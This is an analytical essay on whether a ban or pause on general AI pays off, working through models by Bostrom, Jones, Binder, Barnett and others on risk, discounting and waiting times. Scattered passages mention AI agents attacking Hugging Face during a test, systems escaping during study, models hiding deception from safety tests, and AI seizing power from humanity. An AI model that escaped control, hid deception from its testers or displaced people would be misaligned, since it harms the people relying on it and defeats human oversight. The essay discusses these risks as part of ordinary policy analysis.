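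But cutting a 10 percent risk by a third of a percentage point leaves 9.7 percent. On these assumptions, the spending is a bargain but a poor substitute for a ban that could remove most of the danger. Larger budgets would reduce the risk further, but never by more than half. Jones also assumes that researchers have ten years before the danger arrives. If companies could launch a dangerous system next year, the funding would have to produce ten years of results in one, and some experiments can't be hurried. Governments may then need a ban to give the research time to work.

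Society might be willing to give up far more than 1 percent. Even with γ at 1, Growiec and Prettner calculate that people should permanently give up 87.5 percent of their annual consumption to avoid a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because growth of 30 percent a year would return people to their original level of consumption within seven years. The calculation also assumes that the money would remove the entire risk, which nobody knows how to do.

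### Whether γ applies to extinction

Most estimates of γ come from ordinary economic behaviour, such as how people spread their spending over time, and are usually above 1. Harsimony gives about 1.5 as typical, which is also Growiec and Prettner's preferred value. If narrow AI adds no growth, Jones's equation implies that a permanent ban is worthwhile when the risk exceeds 36 percent for a γ of 1, 10 percent for 1.5 and 5 percent for 2. Many experts' estimates of the risk fall within that range, so a modest change in γ can change whether they should support a permanent ban.

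None of this behaviour involves a risk of human extinction. Growiec and Prettner warn that one parameter has to describe both how people spread consumption over time and how much extinction risk they would accept, and nobody has shown that the two are linked. They also suggest that people may be more willing to risk their own deaths than humanity's, because their families usually outlive them. Like Bostrom, Jones treats a risk of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of the same share of the population, but he concedes that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the cutoffs.

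The fixed maximum on utility is one of two other assumptions that make the cutoffs too low. New inventions can improve life in ways that more of the existing goods can't. The richest person in 1800, for example, couldn't buy antibiotics at any price. If general AI raised the maximum from 7 to 10 when γ is 2, unlimited income would justify a risk of up to 35 percent instead of 7.1 percent. The surprising result that even infinite wealth is worth little depends on assuming that the maximum can't rise.

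The other is that the ratio of six describes the average American, and poorer people gain more from growth. In the example where narrow AI delivers 3 percent growth and general AI delivers 10 percent, the average American should accept a risk of 3.4 percent, while someone with the same utility function but a quarter of the consumption should accept about 15 percent. Most of humanity is poorer than the average American, so a cutoff for the whole world should be higher than Jones's.

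The cutoffs also apply to a single gamble. A society that accepted a 4.9 percent risk for each of five new systems would face a total risk of about 22 percent. Each launch would need its own gain in growth to justify it, and later gains would be worth less because people would already be rich.

### Whether such growth is plausible

Growth of 10 percent a year would be extraordinary. Electricity, semiconductors and the internet all failed to lift growth above 2 percent, according to notes on a 2023 talk by Jones (Princeton's Markus Academy, 2023). Jones thinks AI could be different because it might produce new ideas itself, but he describes the 10 percent as giving AI the benefit of the doubt. Slower growth would strengthen the case for a ban. If γ is 2 or more, though, the growth rate matters less, because even infinite growth raises the cutoff by only a few points.

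The futures with the greatest gains are probably also the riskiest. Jones expects this because both the gains and the risk require extremely capable AI. Growiec and Prettner argue that growth of 20 to 30 percent is possible only if people hand over the main decisions to AI, because human managers and officials would otherwise slow it down. If they are right, general AI that stays firmly under human control can't deliver that growth, and a ban gives up much less income than in the most optimistic forecasts.

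## What waiting buys: safer general AI later

Most of the calculations so far compared launching general AI now with a ban that makes it perfectly safe. Safety research is more likely to lower the risk a little each year, while people keep dying of diseases that general AI might cure. Eventually, another year of research won't lower the risk enough to make up for those deaths. The best time to launch therefore depends on how fast AI becomes safer, and a narrow-only policy can change that speed.

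### The best time to launch

Bostrom derives the best waiting time from four quantities:

- p₀ is the starting risk, the chance of catastrophe if the launch happened today.
- r is the rate at which safety research lowers that risk. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, r is 0.105 (slightly above 0.10 because the model lets the risk fall continuously).
- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1 in 40.
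- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1 in 1,400.

Suppose the risk has fallen to p and people are deciding whether to wait a little longer. For each year of waiting, they get a year of ordinary life. Research also lowers the risk by r × p, which is worth r × p ÷ m₁ years because a successful launch brings 1 ÷ m₁ years of life. But a fraction m₀ of people die during the wait, and each of them loses a (1 − p) chance of the long life. People should launch when the gain from waiting equals the loss:

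1 + r × p ÷ m₁ = m₀ × (1 − p) ÷ m₁

Solving for p gives the level of risk at which to launch:

p = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

The risk after t years is p₀e^(−rt), so it reaches that level after

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the result is negative, the risk is already low enough and people should launch at once.

In Bostrom's model, if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 18.6 percent, whatever the starting risk. That takes about 8 months from 20 percent, 9.4 years from 50 percent, and 13.8 years from 80 percent. If the risk starts at 10 percent, the median in the AI Impacts survey, it is best to launch immediately.

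These waits are short partly because Bostrom's death rate predicts almost three times as many deaths as actually occur in the near future. The table applies his formula to two lower rates as well:

| Starting risk | Bostrom's death rate | Narrow medicine halves that rate | Actual number of deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | No wait | No wait | 4.5 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 6.6 years | 11 years |
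| 50% | 9.4 years | 15 years | 20 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 20 years | 24 years |

The longest waits in the last column are somewhat too long, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

Ten years of progress at this speed removes about 65 percent of any starting risk. A ten-year ban would lower a 10 percent risk to 3.5 percent, slightly above the level of about 3 percent that would justify the ban with the actual number of deaths. A 30 percent risk would fall to 10.5 percent, which is just low enough to justify the ban even with Bostrom's death rate.

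### Fast and slow progress both favour short waits

Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent. If research lowers it by 1 percent a year, it is still 45 percent after ten years, and more than a fifth of people die in that time at Bostrom's death rate, so launching at once would be better for them. If research lowers the risk by 90 percent a year, it falls to 5 percent after one year and 0.5 percent after two, so further waiting removes very little risk. The best wait is then 1.7 years. For this starting risk, the best wait is longest, at just under ten years, when research lowers the risk by about 8 percent a year.

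Very long waits make sense only if the starting risk is extremely high. If research lowers the risk by 1 percent a year, the best wait is 14.3 years for a starting risk of 80 percent and 35.5 years for 99 percent. (Bostrom also gives 14.3 years for 95 percent, but his formula gives 31.4.) If the risk is 99 percent and research never lowers it, people should never launch general AI.

Faster progress on safety also makes the launch safer. It is best to launch when the risk has fallen to 18.6 percent if it falls by 10 percent a year, 3.4 percent if it falls by half each year, and about 1 percent if it falls by 90 percent a year. A government that pays for better safety research during a ban could therefore end the ban sooner and with less risk.

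### One person's survival and humanity's

Binder's earlier and simpler model, which Bostrom mentions, considers only whether humanity survives. In each year of waiting, there is some background risk, λ (lambda), that a nuclear war or another disaster destroys humanity before superintelligence can help prevent it. Humanity should launch when another year of safety research would raise the chance of a successful launch by the same proportion as the background risk lowers the chance of surviving that long. If the risk from AI falls at a steady rate r, that happens at

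p = λ ÷ (λ + r)

This is almost the same as Bostrom's formula, but with humanity's yearly risk of destruction in place of a person's yearly risk of death. Humanity's risk is much smaller, so the wait is much longer. If that risk is 0.1 percent a year, and the risk from AI starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, humanity should wait until the risk from AI is just below 1 percent. The wait is then 29 years instead of 8 months.

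Binder concluded from this difference that company leaders who care mostly about their own lives might launch as soon as the risk drops below 18.6 percent. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 25 to 15 percent could then lead them to launch decades earlier than would be best for humanity as a whole.

Haggstrom objects to Bostrom's choice to count only people alive today in his paper. Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future matter greatly, so the paper shocked readers who knew him as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. Bostrom says he is leaving the impersonal view to later work. Haggstrom calls this a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as mere results of a calculation. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for both what he publishes now and what he postpones.

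Haggstrom also complains that the paper measures people's wellbeing rather than what they want. Bostrom does consider that people care about each other. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake, but he expects the two to roughly cancel out. Haggstrom replies that he also cares about people who haven't been born yet, and nothing in the calculation cancels that out. He considers it unacceptable paternalism to impose a large risk of extinction on people for their own good, even if they are confused about what they really want, and the prospect of policymakers acting on the paper gives him "nightmares".

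When readers raised similar complaints, Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as a complete ethics, and that it can be worth working out what one part of a more complex view implies. That is a good defence of the calculation but a weaker one of the paper's slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which sounds like advice to everyone. The gap between 8 months and 29 years suggests that people should decide whose interests count before taking a waiting time from the formula.

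### Bostrom's phases

The simple formula assumes that research lowers the risk at a steady rate. Bostrom actually expects much of the progress to come soon after a general system exists, when researchers can test the finished system under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work. Before then, they have to guess how it will behave from weaker systems. He divides the process into phases and assumes a rate for each:

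| Phase | Situation | Length | Yearly fall in risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Researchers have only weaker systems | Up to 20 years | 5 or 10% |
| 2a | The general system exists, and the easiest discoveries remain | 3.6 months | 70% |
| 2b | Advanced AI tools help, but the easiest discoveries are gone | 1 year | 25% |
| 2c | Harder problems remain | 5 years | 5 or 10% |
| 2d | Only fundamental problems remain | No limit | 2% |

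A narrow-only policy makes phase 1 longer. At these rates, a ten-year ban with progress of 5 percent a year would lower the risk by 40 percent, while phases 2a and 2b would lower it by 48 percent in about 16 months.

Bostrom therefore favours getting to general AI quickly and then pausing before its release. In most of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. It often ends after exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years, because he assumes that progress slows at those points.

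His results are even less favourable to a ban if people can also choose how soon to build general AI. Suppose it would normally arrive in ten years, with safety improving by 5 percent a year until then. If the starting risk is 20 or 50 percent, the best plan is to build the system at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule. Only at a starting risk of about 95 percent is it best to launch as late as year ten. (These results also discount later years and assume that life after the launch is twice as good.)

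One weakness of this argument is that the model puts all the danger at launch. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had decided they were safe to release. A much more capable system could also escape while researchers were studying it, so the months that Bostrom considers most productive could be among the most dangerous.

### How fast AI becomes safer

No one seems to have measured the rate of safety progress. Bostrom's tables cover rates from zero to 99 percent a year, and he says some of these values may be unrealistically extreme. To measure the rate, researchers would have to know how likely the same system was to cause a catastrophe at two different dates, and they can't reliably measure that even once.

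Surveys of AI risk don't show whether safety research is making progress. The median estimate in the AI Impacts survey rose from 5 to 10 percent between 2023 and 2024, but safety research may still have advanced, because AI also became more capable and the respondents were judging the combined effect. Researchers can measure narrower things, such as how often a model deceives its testers, but a model that had learned to hide its deception would also do well on such a test.

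Interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, might eventually provide better evidence. Amodei compares the goal to an MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. He thinks researchers are now on the right track, but that AI is ahead of interpretability and advancing very quickly. Even if researchers knew when such a scan would be ready, they wouldn't know how much it would lower the risk.

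The best-known recent claim about how much safety a delay would add is rough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for AI companies to slow down. He argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies spent the time on safety. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, companies would use the extra time to run their operations more carefully, align models with human values, improve interpretability and test models for longer.

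If "greatly reduce" means cutting the risk in half, Amodei assumes the risk can fall by 29 to 50 percent a year. For a starting risk of 10 percent, Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of 1.2 to 1.6 years, close to what Amodei asks for. With the actual number of deaths, it gives three to five years. Amodei's estimate of safety progress therefore supports a somewhat longer slowdown than he proposes, but one much shorter than a ten-year ban.

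In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks of building AI can be very small with the right choices, and rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. But he gives no measurement to support this, and he runs Anthropic, which sells general AI. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei mostly asserts this instead of arguing for it. Thezvi writes that Amodei has to believe careful operation and moderate caution are enough, because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy. If they aren't enough, an extra year or two might achieve little.

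### What researchers can learn without general AI

Amodei agrees with Bostrom that researchers need something to study. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or seriously deceive anyone. Using them to study the dangers of advanced AI would have been like trying to understand human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

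The field's history partly supports him. Before OpenAI launched the language model GPT-3 in 2020, safety researchers had nothing like a general system to examine, and they mostly worked on theory, philosophical arguments and small experiments. But the field was also tiny, so its record is a poor guide to what thousands of well-funded researchers could achieve in a decade. Readers of *AI pause will likely backfire* also dispute its claim that safety research needs larger models.

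A ban that applied only to more capable systems would let researchers keep studying today's models. A strict ban that also withdrew existing chatbots would give researchers ten years to work on safety but, if Amodei is right about today's models, could take away their most useful material, unless the law allowed selected laboratories to keep the chatbots for research.

Some progress doesn't depend on general AI. A narrow system that only searches for mathematical proofs could help programmers prove facts about much longer programs than they can handle today, the kind of guarantee Aguirre hopes for. But a proof guarantees only the statement it proves, and nobody knows how to state precisely that a system will never harm people. Companies could also protect their computers better against theft and escape. Governments could train inspectors, learn to track specialised chips and pass liability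 laws. All of this takes years, and governments are unlikely to finish it in the 16 months after general AI appears.

A third option is to approach general AI slowly instead of banning it for years and then building it quickly. Axios' *First look* (July 2026) describes one such plan, whose supporters want a verified slowdown by the United States and China that would spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* similarly defines pacing as controlling when developers reach a given level of capability.

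*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which an Anthropic employee wrote in a personal capacity, gives the main reason for going slowly: at each stage, developers need enough time to make sure that the next generation of AI won't destroy humanity. AI that can do safety research would help them a lot. A ten-year ban followed by a one-year rush would take longer than a decade-long slowdown, but it would give researchers much less time with each new generation of general systems.

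### Whether a late pause would hold

Bostrom's advice depends on people being willing to stop once they have a finished system, when they would give up the most by stopping. A company would have to leave the most valuable product in history unused while its competitors caught up. Bostrom likes the idea of the leading company using its lead to work on safety, but he says it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead amounts to a few months, which is shorter than the 16-month wait his model often recommends.

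Governments or rival companies would therefore have to cooperate, and the response to Amodei's call is discouraging. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown and China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

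Early bans have political problems too. Bostrom warns that people might decide an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one that would have been more useful. He also warns that a temporary ban could become permanent without anyone planning it, because officials might decide every year that one more year would be wise, especially if they are young and healthy enough to wait.

Whether a late pause would hold also changes how much an early ban is worth. The table combines Bostrom's phases and his 1,400 years of life with the actual number of deaths. It shows how high the starting risk must be before a ten-year ban gives people alive today more years of life on average:

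| Safety progress during the ban | With a 16-month pause once general AI exists | With no pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% a year | 29% | 15% |
| 10% a year | 19% | 10% |

The same pause would follow with or without the ban, so the left-hand results show what the ban adds to the pause. A pause that people could rely on would remove much of the risk with far fewer lives lost than under a ban, so a ban would have less risk left to remove. Without such a pause, the ban might give safety researchers the only time they get.

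An early ban might also make a late pause more likely to hold. If governments spent the ten years learning to inspect data centres and building trust with each other, they could more easily stop companies from releasing a finished system. Bostrom's model leaves out this benefit because it assumes people can pause whenever they choose.

### Chips and algorithms that pile up

Under a narrow-only policy, companies would keep improving chips and algorithms, many of which narrow and general systems share. Bostrom warns that when a ban ended, developers could use all this progress at once. AI would then advance explosively, which could be more dangerous than steady progress without a ban, and society wouldn't have had the chance to adapt to weaker systems first. In an extreme case, a dangerous model could run on ordinary consumer hardware, and no government could control it.

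Suppose that the computing power used in the largest training runs would normally grow 4.5-fold a year, and that better algorithms would make each unit of computing power three times as useful each year. Together, these raise effective computing power 13.5-fold a year. If a government freezes the size of training runs but algorithms keep improving at the same rate, a system that was five years away will take about 12 years instead, a delay of about seven years.

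Suppose the government forbids general AI for ten years and then lifts every restriction. By then, algorithms have improved 59,000-fold, which is equivalent to about four years of normal progress. A system that was five years away when the ban began is less than one year away when it ends, even if companies have no more computing power than before. If chips have also accumulated, companies could build it almost immediately. Safety researchers would have hardly any time to study the systems that come just before it.

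The pile-up could be much smaller than this. Developers discover many improvements through large experiments, which a ban on general AI would partly prevent. Companies would also buy fewer chips if they could sell only narrow systems. But narrow AI could still be a huge industry, and a government that encouraged it for medicine and growth would also encourage better chips.

A small amount of extra danger would spoil the case for a ban. If the risk starts at 20 percent and safety progress cuts it by 5 percent a year, a ten-year ban lowers it to 12 percent. Given the actual number of deaths, the ban is worthwhile if the final risk is below about 14.3 percent. If sudden progress after the ban added 2.5 percentage points of risk, people alive today would have been better off without the ban.

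A government could reduce this danger by ending the ban in stages. It might let the largest training runs grow by a fixed amount each year and require safety tests before each increase. That would give researchers time to study each new generation, but the government would have to keep enforcing limits on general AI for years after the ban officially ended.

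## Discount rates and the interests of future people

The calculations in years of life gave a year in the distant future the same weight as a year now and counted only people alive today. Both choices are disputable. Giving later years less weight can make a ban look better or worse. Counting future people can lower the break-even risk for a ten-year ban to almost zero.

### Three reasons to discount

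To discount a future benefit is to give it less weight than the same benefit today. Economists do this for three reasons. People are impatient. They will probably be richer later, so extra income will matter less to them. And a disaster may stop the benefit from arriving at all. The Ramsey formula adds the three together:

discount rate = δ + L + γg

Here δ (delta) is pure time preference, L is an allowance for catastrophe, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and γ is how quickly extra income loses value. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), which guides British officials when they compare public projects, sets δ at 0.5 percent, L at 1 percent, γ (written there as μ) at 1, and g at 2 percent. These values give a discount rate of 3.5 percent a year, so £100 of benefit in 30 years counts as about £36 now.

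The ten-year example should use only δ. Bostrom's model already includes the yearly risk of dying and the risk that the launch kills everyone, so adding L would count those risks twice. The wealth term, γg, applies to income. HM Treasury leaves it out when it discounts health benefits, using a rate of 1.5 percent, because an extra year of life doesn't lose value as people get richer.

If we measured the benefits of general AI in income, the discount rate would need to include the wealth term, which would be 20 percent a year with growth of 10 percent a year and γ at 2. But Jones's growth model already accounts for this effect when it converts income into utility, so his discount rate shouldn't include it again.

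### Why discounting can favour either side

Bostrom tries pure time preference of 1.5, 3 and 5 percent a year. The table applies the equations in his appendix, with the 3 percent rate, to a ten-year ban that makes general AI perfectly safe. It shows how high the risk of launching now must be before the ban benefits people alive today:

| Quality of life after success | Bostrom's death rate, no discounting | Bostrom's death rate, 3% a year | Actual number of deaths, no discounting | Actual number of deaths, 3% a year |
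| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as now | 21.5% | 18.7% | 7.1% | 6.1% |
| Twice as good | 21.8% | 30.5% | 7.4% | 18.9% |

If a successful launch makes life longer but not otherwise better, discounting favours the ban because it reduces the value of the extra years. Without discounting, success gives people 1,400 years instead of 40, which makes a life 35 times as valuable. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, those lifespans are worth about 33 and 18 undiscounted years, so success makes a life only 1.8 times as valuable. People who die during the ban therefore miss much less, but people killed by a failed launch today still lose their next few years, which discounting barely reduces.

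If life after success is also better, even people who survive the ban lose something. They spend ten years living as they do now when they could have been living twice as well. Without discounting, this loss hardly matters, because ten years is a tiny part of 1,400. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, it equals about 13 percent of everything a successful launch today would give them.

With Bostrom's death rate, discounting at 3 percent switches to favouring launching once life after success is about 14 percent better than now. With the actual number of deaths, a 4 percent improvement is enough. General AI might bring that improvement just by making people richer, because in Jones's model a tenfold rise in income adds 15 percent to utility when γ is 2.

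The best waiting time can also rise or fall. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of 9.4 years without discounting and 11.3 years with a 3 percent discount rate. If life after success is twice as good, the wait at 3 percent drops to 6.7 years.

The effect of discounting depends on the rate. At the Treasury's 0.5 percent, the effect is small. With Bostrom's death rate, the break-even risk is 21.0 percent if life is only longer and 23.4 percent if it is also twice as good. At 3 percent, discounting can determine whether to support a ban. Someone who puts the default risk at 10 percent and uses the actual number of deaths should support a ban that removes all the risk, unless they discount at that higher rate and expect life to become much better.

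### Impatience on behalf of other people

A person can reasonably want a holiday this year more than next year, but the same impatience is harder to defend when the later benefit goes to somebody else. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, one life saved today counts as much as 2.6 million lives saved 500 years from now.

The British government has partly accepted this objection. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change, called pure time preference ethically indefensible in irreversible decisions that take a lot of wealth from future people. HM Treasury now tells officials to repeat the calculation with pure time preference (δ) set to zero when a project's effects last more than 50 years.

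In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report that the Treasury commissioned, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend dropping that second calculation. They would keep δ at 0.5 percent, although they note that some views of welfare put it at zero. For projects that affect several generations, they want officials to publish the undiscounted benefits over time, so that people can discuss fairness separately. Beyond 125 years, they would stop using a standard rate and analyse welfare directly. This advice is also sensible for a ban on general AI, because a single discounted total does not show who gets the benefits and when.

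### The argument from an enormous future

On the impersonal view, the lives of possible future people count, whoever they turn out to be. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) made the best-known argument about what this view implies for delay.

Nick Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" starts by estimating how many people there could be. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 (ten trillion) stars. If ten billion people could live around each one, every second of delay in settling them would lose the potential for more than ten trillion lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 potential lives a second.

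He then assumes that these lives would be worth living, that their value adds up, and that one person's happiness counts just as much if many others are happy or if it comes later. So far, this seems to be an argument for hurrying, because settling the stars one second earlier would create trillions of extra lives.

Galaxies last for billions of years, and people today can realistically change the date of space settlement only by years or decades. Extinction would lose all of those billions of years. Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because 1 percent of even one billion years is 10 million years.

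By this reasoning, a ten-year ban is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point. Nearly everyone who thinks the ban would reduce the risk thinks it would do so by more than that. But if the ban drove developers into secrecy and on balance made a catastrophe slightly more likely, the size of the future would count just as heavily against it.

The argument also does not support a permanent ban. If people need general AI to settle other stars, banning it forever would lose most of humanity's potential, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Even a temporary ban is doubtful if governments might never lift it. If there is a 5 percent chance that they never do, and narrow AI could never make settlement possible, the ban would have to reduce existential risk by more than five percentage points to be worthwhile.

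Pure time preference also undermines the argument. Bostrom says the loss from delay would still be enormous with some discounting. But at a constant discount rate of 0.5 percent a year, cutting risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of only about two years. A delay of 10 million years is justified only if the rate is practically zero.

### Why Bostrom's later advice is so different

The 2026 paper recommends waiting months or a few years, and often not waiting at all. The 2003 paper already contained the beginnings of this view, in a section for utilitarians who care only about people who exist or will come to exist, so the change is less of a reversal than it looks.

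If nobody alive today could live long enough to benefit from settling the stars, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person on average. Bostrom considered this a very important problem, like world poverty, hunger and disease, but not one that outweighs everything else. He thought it would be overconfident, though, to put the chance of a breakthrough that let some people live that long below 1 percent. To benefit, people would have to escape death from old age as well as from catastrophe, so he concluded that those who hold this view should put more emphasis on speed.

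The later paper quantifies that balance. It gives different advice from the 2003 argument mainly because it counts only people alive today.

### Children born during the ban

About 130 million children are born each year, so about 1.3 billion would be born during a ten-year ban. Under the person-affecting view, the people who count are those who will exist whatever we choose, and it's not obvious that the same children would be born without a ban.

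Almost none of the children born under a ban on general AI would have existed without it, apart from those already in the womb when it began. As Bostrom explained in a footnote in 2003, any policy with large effects changes which sperm fertilises which egg, so different children are born. A ban would change people's jobs, incomes and daily routines, and therefore when couples conceive. On the strict view that counts only people who would exist under either policy, the effects on these children give us no reason to choose one policy over the other.

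The strict view is hard to accept. A couple who plan to have a child next year care about the world it will grow up in, even though a small change in when they conceive could mean a different child. The view's recommendations can also change over time. When the ban ends, those 1.3 billion children exist and count fully. They are young, so they lose little by waiting for safer AI, and a government that counts everyone alive at that point has a new reason to extend the ban.

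Suppose instead that these children count as much as anyone else, and that if they are never born, they lose the 1,400 years they would have lived. With the actual number of deaths, the break-even risk for the ten-year ban falls only from 7.1 to 6.6 percent. But there is no good reason to stop counting at the end of the ban. If births continue at the same rate and everyone born in the next thousand years counts, the break-even risk is about 0.4 percent. So people who aren't persuaded by figures like 10^29 can still hold that a fairly small risk justifies a ban, as long as they care about the next few dozen generations.

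Defenders of the person-affecting view can reply that a child who is never conceived isn't there to lose anything. This is a serious point, and it explains why many people feel no duty to have as many happy children as they can. But the argument is less convincing when it also removes any reason to care how well next year's children will live.

### Whether AI successors would carry on the value

Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote the Epoch essay on broad automation, argues that supporters of delay misapply the argument from an enormous future. An asteroid that wiped out all intelligent life would leave the galaxies empty, but an AI that killed or displaced humanity might go on to settle them. Barnett thinks this would be a disaster for the people who died. Still, a utilitarian who counts all conscious beings equally has no reason to insist that the future's inhabitants be human. He concludes that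 the usual case for delay depends on a preference for the human species.

If the distant future is secure either way, the interests of people alive today decide the question, and Barnett thinks they favour speed. In his example, a ten-year pause halves the risk from 2 to 1 percent. At 68 million deaths a year, 680 million people, or 8.3 percent of the world's population, die during the pause. The comparison assumes that AI would have saved all of them and that the pause removes very little risk. One critic agreed that, if future people count for nothing, a pause would have to remove about a percentage point of risk each year to be worthwhile, but expected it to remove more.

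Critics also doubt that AI successors would be as valuable as Barnett suggests, because such successors might feel nothing, and a galaxy full of them would then be worth no more than an empty one. Barnett answers that several leading theories of consciousness imply that machines can be conscious. This answer shows that conscious successors are possible, but not how likely they are or whether their lives would be good.

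Other critics worry that an AI that seized power by force might share none of our values, whereas our grandchildren will probably share many of them, because they will have our genes and much of our culture. Barnett replies that this judges the future by human standards, and that every generation dies and is replaced by another with somewhat different values. The comparison is weak, because parents normally raise the generation that replaces them and are not killed by it.

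A utilitarian who values satisfying preferences can also object without favouring any species, because most living people strongly want humanity to continue, while AIs that don't exist yet have no preferences. Barnett doubts that people care so much about the species. He thinks most would choose a hundred years of utopia followed by painless extinction over two years of misery followed by a new population of humans. They probably would, but they may still care about the species. The example only shows that they care more about a century of their own happiness.

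Barnett's best point is that nobody has good evidence about whether an AI civilisation would be better or worse than a human one. He concludes that delay shouldn't be the default. But wrongly going ahead would be a more serious mistake than wrongly waiting. People who wait can still create AI successors if they later learn that these would be wonderful, while nobody can undo the replacement of humanity by an AI civilisation that turns out to be worthless.

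Barnett's objection also removes the case for a long delay only if the successors can be expected to do at least as well as humans would. If they were expected to achieve 90 percent of the value of a human future, replacing humanity would lose the other 10 percent, and reducing the risk by one percentage point would still justify a delay of a million years. Barnett finds it plausible that the successors would do about as well as humans, but doesn't claim to have shown it.

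He has a separate objection that doesn't involve AI successors. He rejects any moral theory in which the interests of 10^23 possible people make those of everyone alive negligible. Many people will agree with him, but they can still give future people some weight without deciding every moral question by how many people are affected.

### A future that stays dangerous

The philosopher David Thorstad questions the assumption that humanity will last for billions of years if it survives the next few decades. People who think extinction is likely this century often expect later centuries to be dangerous too. If they are right, humanity's future is probably short, so preventing extinction this century would protect far fewer future people than the assumption implies.

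Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 percent in every century, and each century that humanity survives is equally valuable. Humanity would then survive four more centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk would raise the average to five. If the risk were 1 percent per century, the average would rise from 99 to 100. Making this century safe is therefore worth exactly one extra century, however high or low the risk.

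A continuing risk works like the L in the Ramsey formula. Even someone with no pure time preference has to give later centuries less weight, because there may be no people to enjoy them. In the 20 percent example, a ban that wasted ten whole years, a tenth of a century, would have to remove a tenth of this century's risk, or two percentage points, to break even. That is far below Bostrom's 21.5 percent for people alive today but two million times the figure implied by his 2003 argument.

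The usual reply is that the danger may be temporary. Once humanity has safe superintelligence or has spread to many planets, the risk might fall to almost nothing and stay there. Even if there is only a 1 percent chance that this happens and that humanity then lasts a billion years, removing one percentage point of risk today is still worth a delay of about 100,000 years. Thorstad's argument shows how much depends on that chance, and it's hard to see how anyone could estimate it. Supporters of a ban also have to explain how the risk would fall, because if safe general AI is the most likely way to end the dangerous period, a permanent ban would prolong it.

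## Other catastrophes that could strike during the delay

A ten-year ban on general AI also means ten more years of exposure to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that a safe superintelligence might prevent.

### Risks that accumulate and risks that people face once

Nuclear war is an accumulating risk, because one could start in any year and the total chance of one grows for as long as countries keep the weapons. The first launch of superintelligence is a one-time risk, because most of the danger comes from the launch itself, however long people wait. Delay adds years of exposure to accumulating risks, but it also gives researchers time to make the launch safer.

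Other new technologies may also bring one-time risks, and the order in which they arrive matters. Suppose superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and a new way of making pathogens carries an 8 percent risk. If superintelligence arrives first, goes well and protects people from the pathogens, the total risk is 10 percent. If the pathogens arrive first, people face both dangers and the total is 17.2 percent. A ban that reversed the order would have to cut the risk from AI to about 2.2 percent to keep the total at 10 percent. But a ten-year ban reverses the order only if the other technology arrives within those ten years.

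### How large the background risk is

Very little of the background risk comes from nature. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. From that record, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, conclude that the natural extinction rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. If the yearly chance of extinction is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt), so a species would have about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years at the higher rate and about a one-in-ten chance at the lower. A rate of 1 in 87,000 would add only about 0.01 percentage points of risk in ten years.

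One objection is that only a species that survived can look back at its record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if extinction were common, the few species that lasted long enough to do science would mostly have got there quickly, and so would have short histories. In their simplest model, correcting for this survivorship bias less than doubles the limits. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites a better objection from the risk researcher Seth Baum, that modern civilisation may be more fragile even if the hazards are the same as before.

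The method says almost nothing about dangers that humans created. People have lived with atomic bombs for 81 years, and even if the bombs had carried a 2.8 percent risk of extinction every year, humanity would have had a one-in-ten chance of lasting this long. For these dangers, the estimates are mostly expert judgment. The best-known are Ord's in *The Precipice*, for the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. The last column spreads each evenly over the century:

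| Cause | Ord's estimate for the century | Average per decade (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.33 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 | 0.33 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 | 0.20 |
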